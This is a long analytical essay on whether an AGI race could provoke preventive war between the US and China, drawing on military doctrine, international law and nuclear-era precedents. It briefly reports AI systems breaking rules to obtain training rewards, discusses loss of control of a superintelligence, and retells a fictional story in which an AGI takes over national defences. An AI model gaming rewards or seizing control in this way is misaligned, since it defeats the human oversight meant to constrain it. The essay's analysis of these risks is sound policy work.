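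This is a concern for AGI because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a laboratory. Another difficulty is that Debs and Monteiro assume a government decides whether to arm, but private companies are developing AGI to make money, and their governments might not stop them even under threat.

### Fear that the rival will lose control

A state might also attack because it expects its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, which could then endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that a state has a reason to sabotage a reckless rival whether or not the rival can control what it builds.

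This motive does not depend on a commitment problem. A Chinese leader who fully trusted American intentions might still worry about American carelessness. Evidence that American engineers could control superintelligence would ease that worry, but promises to use it kindly would not. The evidence so far is not very reassuring. Rendall and colleagues say that, to get rewards in training, AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The doubts that Axios reported among American AI employees would not reassure a Chinese leader either.

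The leading state could also have this fear. American officials might worry that a Chinese laboratory would copy a powerful model without its safeguards. Because they would fear an accident, it would matter little to them that the Chinese model was slightly worse than the best American one.

Both sides would suffer from a loss of control, so they should find it easier to agree on this problem than on the balance of power. The worried state could show its rival the evidence or offer technical help. These efforts might fail if the rival's leaders thought the danger was exaggerated. The leaders might also knowingly accept the risk, because they would get most of the benefits if the system worked, while everyone would share the harm if it did not.

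Whether an attack would make sense depends on how much it would reduce the danger. Suppose an attack carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, and the attacker's leaders think nuclear war would be about as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. The attack would then have to lower the chance of losing control by more than ten percentage points. If it would only halve that chance, because the rival would rebuild or another country would take its place, the chance would have to be above 20% without an attack.

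Experts do not agree on any figure nearly that precise. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that AI seeking power for its own ends poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The attacker would also have to stop or greatly slow its own project. If it bombed a rival's laboratory for being reckless and then raced ahead itself, the world might be no safer, and few people would believe its stated reason for attacking.

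*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that relations between the great powers could become more volatile as superintelligence approaches, but it recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach addresses a state's fear of an accident better than its fear of domination by a rival, because a rival that also wants to avoid an accident has its own reasons to cooperate.

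### What leaders believe

Leaders will act on what they think AGI can do, and they could easily be wrong. Mueller argues in his chapter that the AI race would cause a war only if leaders became more interested in using force, whether from fear, hatred, overconfidence or something else, and then decided that force was a good idea despite the risks. Both depend on what leaders believe, so he thinks that how fast a rival is really approaching AGI matters less to the risk of war than how fast leaders think it is.

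A false belief could therefore cause a war, but it could also prevent one. If AGI would give the United States a decisive advantage but Chinese leaders thought it was just another useful technology, they would have no reason to risk a war over it.

In RAND's exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought AGI would give the first state an advantage wanted a more aggressive response from the American government, one that would have required bypassing its usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Their views on how much time there was to act also depended on how they defined AGI. Nobody in an exercise has to live with the consequences, so real leaders might be more careful. But the participants were responding to the same basic scenario, so the differences between them came largely from what they already believed.

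Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the risk of an attack depends on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI will transform the world. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because persuading leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely, but saying little leaves them unprepared. Saying little seems worse, because leaders who had never thought about AGI might form their first opinion of it during a crisis, from an alarming intelligence report.

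Disbelief in superintelligence is probably one of the strongest current restraints on an attack. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They add that this could also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. Delaney breaks the case that China would attack into several claims, the first of which is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Doubts about language models among influential people in China weaken this claim, because it concerns what China expects.

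Disbelief may be a weaker restraint in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues cite both as signs of a belief in a race. A president who took Trump's slogan literally would find second place hard to accept, though the slogan does not mean that Trump would go to war.

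Chinese leaders might also believe that AGI is important and still see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that they could let the United States do the expensive work of inventing AGI, steal what they need, and try to put it to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company, and so worry less about what it would do with one. China's emphasis on adoption fits this strategy fairly well, but it would also fit a lack of interest in AGI.

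### Reasons to hold back

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary in Spanish and English of a paper on preventive attacks, says that uncertainty about AGI could either encourage or discourage an attack. Leaders who do not know what AGI will do may imagine the worst and feel strong pressure to act. They may also be reluctant to take a great risk when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is.

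In the model, suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being right, and the balance of power will not change if it is false. With p = 0.6, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, attacking is still worth 0.4. Waiting is now worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.35, because there is a 70% chance that A will be just as strong later. Attacking is therefore slightly better for A, even though the alarm is probably false.

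Suppose the leaders think there is only an even chance that AGI would shift power so dramatically, even if the rival is close to it. The chance of a shift falls to 15%, and waiting is worth about 0.41, slightly more than attacking. A small change in what leaders believe can therefore change whether they attack, if they expect war to do little damage. They need to be much surer of a shift if they expect war to do great damage: at c = 0.4, waiting is better unless the chance of a shift is above about 44%.

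Even this overstates the case for attacking, because it assumes the government must attack now or never. A government that waits a few months can collect more evidence and attack later if the danger turns out to be real. Waiting is dangerous only if the rival might build AGI or become much harder to attack in the meantime, which depends partly on how suddenly AGI would arrive.

The attack might also fail. If A's chance of success falls from 60% to 30% in the original example, attacking is worth 0.1, no better than waiting. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that threats and sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. It also warns that a state could be wrong about which data centre holds the rival's most advanced project,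 particularly if the rival has begun to hide its work.

An attack that delays a rival's project helps only if the attacker can use the time, for instance to catch up or negotiate. The rival would probably hide its next project better and spend more on it. It would also have a new reason to use AGI against the attacker, so an attack meant to prevent domination could make the rival more likely to seek it.

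Nuclear risk is the strongest reason for restraint, though it applies mainly to open attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like a harmless activity. A leader would have to explain to the public, the army and allied governments why destroying a data centre was worth risking a nuclear war. Mueller adds that leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

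Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think that leaders might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They point to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when the United States took that risk to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. The example only partly supports their argument, because President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade and a secret deal, which gave both governments time to back down. The missiles were also visible in photographs, and everyone understood what they could do.

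Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, because several of the usual restraints would weaken at about the same time. Leaders could no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or assume it was years away, and they might expect their nuclear deterrent to stop working soon. They would still not know whether an attack would succeed, and their rival could still retaliate, but they might have only weeks to weigh those risks.

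## Do doctrines of battlefield supremacy make an early attack more likely?

Leaders with only weeks to decide would rely heavily on their officers, who learn what wins wars from doctrine, the principles their military teaches about how to fight. Doctrine usually includes a theory of victory, which the political scientist Christopher Twomey defines as beliefs about what makes military power effective and how to use it. An officer taught that the side with the faster AI wins will probably find a rival's AGI more alarming than an officer taught that industrial output and endurance win wars.

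Neither the United States nor China has published a doctrine for AGI, but both have published a great deal about the AI they expect to use soon. These texts show how each military thinks about speed and information. Any account of what their officers would advise in an AGI crisis is an inference.

### What the United States wants from military AI

American officials have wanted AI mainly for "decision advantage", which means helping commanders decide better and faster than the enemy. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) divides this advantage into five parts: understanding the battlefield, adapting plans and forces, fast and precise "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it), reliable supply, and efficient office work. None of these requires striking first, and a defender also needs all five.

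The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, puts much more weight on speed in its AI strategy of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He wants troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI does what people intend. One of his seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a kill chain.

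In June, President Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum is about buying software, hiring experts and finding enough compute, though the promise sounds like a bid for domination. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, which is in tension with Hegseth's tolerance for imperfect alignment. Trump tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, so a future president is more likely to receive an alarming report about it. Neither he nor Hegseth mentions AGI.

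The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has even less to do with AGI. Its task is to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. Hegseth announced it in September 2026 to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress would have to authorise the new command, though the officials who signed the memo think Hegseth could delegate some existing powers without waiting. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415.

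### What China wants from it

China's official strategy is "active defence", which Chinese leaders say means that China will not attack unless attacked, but will then certainly counterattack. China's 2019 defence white paper kept this principle and the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to MERICS's *Presenting China as a responsible power*. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports that the government repeated the nuclear promise in November 2025, and that American intelligence alleged China had put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The nuclear promise does not cover cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes.

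Active defence is also less restrictive than it sounds. The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, distinguished the first shot in politics from the first shot in battle. Under this distinction, if another country violates China's sovereignty, Chinese forces may fire first and still count as defending themselves. China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack". Its leaders could try to describe an attack on an American data centre that way, but they would struggle to explain how a company training a model in Texas had violated Chinese territory.

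Once a war starts, Chinese doctrine is much more offensive. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018) describes a theory of victory that Chinese officers developed after watching the United States and its allies defeat Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. The winners of both wars paralysed the enemy's army, so they did not have to annihilate it. The officers concluded that modern war is a contest between systems of sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies. They plan to attack the flow of information between the parts of the enemy's system, its essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, the network of sites that perform those functions, and the timing that coordinates them all. In this theory, an enemy whose system stops working "loses the will and ability to resist". TRADOC (2025), the US Army command responsible for doctrine, gives a similar account.

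Chinese leaders want AI to make this kind of war faster and more automated. They call the result "intelligentised" warfare, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a top priority for Xi Jinping. The five-year plan of March 2026 prioritises this change, according to the defence publisher Janes. In April, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, called the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" and urged the Chinese military to move faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). Chinese military writers also worry about bad data, malfunctions, loss of control and unintended escalation.

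One article in PLA Daily, Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), discusses AGI directly. Rong and Hu warn that AGI could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, which would make war more likely. They think AGI would prevent some miscalculations but might also make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. They advise readers to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI, and insist that people keep control of the technology. Both teach at China's National Defence University, and Hu, a major general, designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. However, the article is a warning rather than a plan, and its English translator found no sign that other military writers had taken it up.

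The American military press has published similar fears. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, begins with a fictional war in 2030. An American AGI takes control of the country's defences because it expects a Chinese attack. Within twelve hours, a Chinese AGI decides that the takeover is almost certainly a threat and strikes. The story is no more official than the Chinese article, but in both, fear of the other side's first strike leads to war.

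### How doctrine could lead to an early strike

If officers believe that the side with faster AI will see first, decide first and win, they will tell their leaders that a rival's AGI could mean defeat in war. In the two-period model of preventive war, with a 60% chance of winning now, a war cost of 0.2 and a weight of 0.9 on the future, a state waits if it expects its chance of winning to fall to 55% but attacks if it expects a fall to 50%. A modest exaggeration of what a faster enemy could do might therefore lead a state to attack when it would otherwise have waited.

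The doctrine also gives an advantage to whichever side attacks sensors and networks first, because a force that depends on satellites and data links can do much less once they fail. Each side would therefore prefer to disable the other's systems before losing its own, even if neither wanted the war.

Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1. Peace gives each of them half, and a war costs each of them 0.2. The side that strikes first wins 60% of the time, so striking first is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and being struck first is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If q is the chance that the rival is about to strike, then waiting is worth

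0.5(1 − q) + 0.2q

and attacking is better only if q is above one in three. If the first striker wins 65% of the time, the threshold drops to about one in seven. At 70%, attacking is worth as much as peace, so the slightest suspicion is enough to tip the balance.

Nobody can measure the first striker's advantage in peacetime, so leaders have to rely on their officers' estimates, which doctrine can influence. Officers who teach that the opening blow decides a war may put the advantage at 70%, where more sceptical officers would put it at 55%. The danger of nuclear escalation means leaders can overestimate the advantage by more before an attack seems worthwhile. If that danger raises the expected losses from war to 0.5, a leader who puts the advantage at 65% should attack only if the rival is more likely than not to be about to strike.

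This calculation applies to preemption, so an AGI project still months from completion would not trigger it. But if one government had already moved forces or begun hacking because of the project, there would be reasons for preemption as well as prevention.

Fear of losing the networks also leaves leaders less time to decide. A commander who expects to lose contact with headquarters in the first minutes will want permission to fire before the attack comes. A government that grants this permission has less control over how a war begins, and a rival that notices may conclude that an attack is near. AI could make this worse by speeding up the search for targets while leaders still need hours to talk to one another.

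Doctrine could also turn commercial data centres into targets. Hegseth wants to give three million soldiers and civilian staff access to America's leading AI models. If those models help to plan and run American operations, Chinese officers taught to attack an enemy's command and information systems may also target the buildings where the models run. Much classified work takes place in separate facilities, so this would not apply to every data centre. Still, a strike meant to slow American forces near Taiwan might also destroy chips that were training the next model, and American leaders might conclude that AGI had been the real target.

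### The cult of the offensive

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether offensive doctrine helped cause the First World War. In 1984 Stephen Van Evera described a "cult of the offensive" in Europe before 1914. Generals and many politicians believed that attacking was easier than defending, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. The French army attacked in the Ardennes in August 1914, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on the 22nd alone.

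According to Van Evera, this belief made war more likely by encouraging governments to mobilise before their rivals, keep their plans secret and present opponents with faits accomplis. It also made a rival's future growth more frightening. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. The plan required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, which left diplomats almost no time once Germany mobilised. Russia was meanwhile improving its army and railways, and would soon be able to mobilise too quickly for the plan to work. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, urged the foreign minister to consider a preventive war while Germany could still win.

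Jack Snyder, also writing in 1984, asked why armies had chosen such plans. He argued that attacking suits armies as organisations because it lets them choose the time and place of battle and helps them justify large budgets and freedom from civilian interference. French officers had a further reason, since a defensive plan would have relied on reservists, whom many republican politicians preferred but the officers distrusted. Pentagon officials may have a similar incentive today. Hegseth has ordered monthly reports on how fast each of his priority projects puts AI into use, so the people who run them have a professional interest in believing that speed wins.

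Several scholars have challenged this account of 1914. Marc Trachtenberg argued that leaders knew mobilisation meant war and did not lose control of events. Keir Lieber used newer evidence from German archives to argue that the general staff expected a long and terrible war, so faith in a quick victory cannot explain why Germany fought. Scott Sagan pointed out that some of the offensive plans protected allies. If Russia had stayed behind its own borders, Germany could have sent nearly its whole army against France. For the same reason, a purely defensive American doctrine might frighten Taiwan even if it reassured China.

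Preemptive wars are also rare. Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack, and found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Many militaries had offensive doctrines during those years, so such a doctrine is not enough to cause a war. Reiter's count is weaker evidence about preventive war, which is more common and closer to the AGI case. Moltke's advice is the better parallel, because he feared what Russia would be able to do in 1917.

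The generals of 1914 had studied recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria, where entrenched troops with modern rifles inflicted heavy losses on attackers. Many still misjudged how strong defence had become. Officers today have seen drones and AI used in Ukraine and Iran, but nobody has fought a war with AGI.

### When the law allows a state to strike first

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which on the strictest reading means a state must wait until the attack has begun. Many lawyers, particularly American and British ones, think states still have the right they had before the Charter to stop an imminent attack.

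They usually trace that right to the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada until British forces burned it in 1837. American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response must also be proportionate. An attack on an unfinished AI model would fail Webster's test, because the attacking government would have had months to deliberate.

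After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration tried to loosen the test of imminence. Its 2002 National Security Strategy argued that the test had to change because terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might strike without visible preparations. The United States might need to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Bush's officials called this preemption, although much of it was prevention. They also wanted American forces strong enough to dissuade rivals from trying to equal them. They warned other countries not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression.

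Most governments did not accept the broader doctrine. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but must take a more distant danger to the Security Council. Going to the Council would not help in this case, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. China took a stricter position than the panel in 2005, when it opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51 and described self-defence as a response to armed attack. If China feared being second, it would have to abandon its stated view of the law to justify a strike, while the United States could at least cite its 2002 strategy.

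Some lawyers judge imminence by whether a state still has time to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyberwar by legal experts, says a state may act in the last window of opportunity before an attack. A government might claim that this window closes when its rival finishes AGI, because resistance would then be hopeless. But the manual also requires the opponent to be clearly committed to attacking. Training a model does not show such a commitment, particularly if the developer is a company that plans to sell access to it. In the collection from Perry World House, Erin Dumbacher classes AGI with information technologies such as the internet, not with weapons. On that view, finishing the model is an early step that may never lead to an attack.

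Developing AGI does not count as an imminent threat under any widely accepted legal test. That might change if spies found orders to use the finished system against another state's nuclear command within days, because the threat would then be a planned attack. Fear that the developer will lose control of its AI is an even weaker legal ground for using force, because an accident is not an armed attack. A state could plead necessity, a separate defence for states facing grave peril, but most lawyers doubt that it can excuse the use of force.

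International law would probably not stop a leader who believed the country's survival was at stake. It could still affect whether allies lent their bases and whether other governments imposed sanctions. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which had a clearer link to weapons than a data centre does.

### Why doctrine may matter less than it seems

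Official texts about supremacy often have more to do with budgets than with war plans. Hegseth's strategy largely aims to make a slow bureaucracy buy software faster. In it, he forbids the use of models that are "months or years old", which suggests that the Pentagon has been slow to adopt new ones. China's ambitions have also exceeded its military's abilities. Many of the capabilities in Engstrom's study were aspirational when he wrote it, and the Chinese military did not yet consider itself fully mechanised. The newest Chinese plans still call for changes that may take many years.

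Slow adoption makes an early attack less tempting only if the rival knows about it. The rival might believe the speeches and overlook the delays, especially if it cannot observe what is happening inside the other military.

Civilian leaders make the final decision in both countries, since the American military answers to the president and China's to the Communist Party. In an AGI crisis, either leader could reject an officer's advice but might find that the officers had prepared few alternatives. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm briefly thought that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the general staff had spent a year working out the railway timetables for the attack in the west.

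Better defence might also make waiting safer. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to capture. He also thinks a new military AGI would have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit. Militaries, he expects, will get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI. If he is right, a state that reaches AGI second loses less than claims of supremacy suggest. He considers preventive war unlikely unless leaders believe those claims.

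Even the Chinese theory of system destruction gives a reason for caution. According to a briefing from the American National Defense University, the theory assumes that the attacker's own system will keep working. An attacker whose networks are as fragile as the enemy's cannot count on that. If both sides had spare satellites, alternative data links and units that could fight without headquarters, the first striker might win only half the time. In the example above, where each side loses 0.2 from war, attacking would then be worth 0.3, and waiting would be worth more unless the rival was certain to attack.

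## What have states done when a rival neared a new weapon?

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. American officials debated attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s and planned attacks on Chinese nuclear sites in the 1960s. The Soviet Union also threatened those sites in 1969. None of these attacks took place, but several states have bombed or sabotaged the nuclear programmes of weaker countries.

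### The Soviet bomb

American air doctrine after the Second World War came close to recommending an early attack. Officers believed no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes one general: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." In January 1947 Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and might use them in a surprise attack. That December, a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini called for a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman and marked the passages on preventive war for his attention.

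The debate over preventive war became public in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, then told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bomb "nests" in a week if ordered to. The air force relieved him of his post. According to Time's *Background For War*, the public went on talking about preventive war after Truman silenced his officials.

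President Truman opposed preventive war against the Soviet Union on principle and later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". A 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret 1950 review of American strategy, rejected preventive war, although it warned that two large atomic arsenals might act as "an incitement to war". President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether he had a duty to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew, but by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

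The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, faced a hostile dictatorship and had generals who favoured striking first, but it did not attack. This is some evidence against the RAND finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. However, the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, too few to be confident of a quick victory, and by the time it had many more, the Soviet Union had some too.

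### China's bomb

By 1963 American spy planes and satellites had found Chinese nuclear plants at Baotou and Lanzhou, but analysts knew little about what went on inside them. President Kennedy feared a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the decade. Declassified documents show that he and his advisers seriously considered preventing it (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*).

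In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, from sabotage and a naval blockade to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought open force was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said the bomb would make China "more restrained".

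Kennedy then discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men to Baotou would be shot down, and said he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

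Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear program. In a 1963 study he wrote that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power, because American weapons could reach China and Chinese weapons could not reach America. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. He warned that the United States might not know about every site, and that China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that a Chinese test would be better than an unprovoked American attack. The president, who was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, agreed. A last approach to the Soviet ambassador failed, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

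Fallout from the test showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. They had thought the Lanzhou plant was behind schedule, but it had been producing highly enriched uranium since January. A raid on Baotou alone would therefore have missed the plant that made the bomb's uranium.

Burr and Richelson conclude that restraint was wise and that the officials who expected China to be cautious were right. Robert Johnson's first study may have mattered as much as the military obstacles, because it gave leaders a reason to think they could live with a Chinese bomb. An adviser who wanted to reassure a president about a rival's AGI would have no equivalent of the almost twenty years of experience with nuclear weapons that Johnson could draw on.

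### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was on very bad terms with the Soviet Union. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant to deter Soviet aggression, but that Soviet leaders saw the ambush as Chinese aggression. They retaliated, moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, and had the crews practise attacks on Chinese nuclear sites.

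Over lunch on 18 August, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials also sounded out the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy. The State Department put the chance of an attack at well below fifty-fifty. Its analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, that China could rebuild, and that the attack might start a long war. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

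It is still unclear whether the Soviet Union meant its threat. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, suggests that Davydov may have been trying to frighten China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both. The threat helped bring China into negotiations. Chinese leaders had dismissed earlier warnings but took the danger seriously after the CIA director told reporters about the Soviet soundings.

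China's leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise Soviet nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Gerson thinks this reaction went well beyond anything the Soviets had intended. A threat to attack a rival's AGI project could go wrong in the same way, even if the state making it only wanted to negotiate.

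### The attacks that went ahead

During the Second World War the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its nuclear research. A British raid failed in 1942. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the site that November, which set production back by a few more months. When the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies took more than a year to close this one plant, and the German bomb project was small.

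In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said the raid had stopped Saddam Hussein from building several bombs. But international inspectors were monitoring the reactor, which would have made it difficult to use for weapons.

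In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that before the Osirak raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The raid removed one route to a weapon but persuaded Saddam to commit to getting one. He started a secret programme with far more money and staff, based on enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. Within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. American bombing during that war missed several nuclear sites, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

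Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 went much better for the attacker. Syria had one reactor, built with North Korean help, which was not yet running. Israel destroyed it. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, did not try to rebuild it. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback". Few governments condemned the raid. Israel's silence probably helped, because it let President Assad pretend that little had happened. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so the raid's long-term effect on its nuclear ambitions is hard to judge.

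Most experts attribute the Stuxnet virus to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant. American officials reportedly estimated that the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, while some outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter. Iran later built more centrifuges, and Iranian hackers attacked American banks over the next few years, perhaps partly in revenge. But Stuxnet did not start a war, so it is the most encouraging precedent for a state considering hacking a rival's AI project.

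In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, using its largest bunker-busting bombs. In an early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Part of the uncertainty was over roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, which inspectors could no longer account for. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so the attackers knew less about the programme than before.

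The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, before even the Pentagon's shorter estimate of the delay from the earlier attack had passed, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). Any delay to the nuclear programme is hard to separate from the wider effects of this war. Khamenei's death may also have weakened a restraint on building a weapon, because he had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam.

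Governments have targeted scientists as well as nuclear facilities. According to researchers at Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. AI researchers might face the same danger, especially if a new method existed mainly in the heads of a few of them.

### What makes an attack more likely

Individual cases can mislead, so for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They included attacks during wars as well as surprise raids like the one on Osirak, as they explain in Good Authority. They then tested which features of the two countries made an attack more likely.

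Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or the target had a highly authoritarian government. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. A state that felt threatened enough would attack even if it expected serious consequences. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the same data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not prove that past conflict causes attacks.

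The finding about retaliation seems to contradict some of the cases. American officials worried about Chinese retaliation in 1964. India planned several attacks on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called one off at the last minute, partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that governments only considered, such as raids they planned and then cancelled out of fear.

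The data also leave out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter the United States or China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, which makes both fit the profile of a target, but China fits it better because it is also authoritarian. All the attacks Fuhrmann surveys on countries without nuclear weapons were on non-democracies, so a Chinese attack on an American laboratory would depart further from the record than an American attack on a Chinese one.

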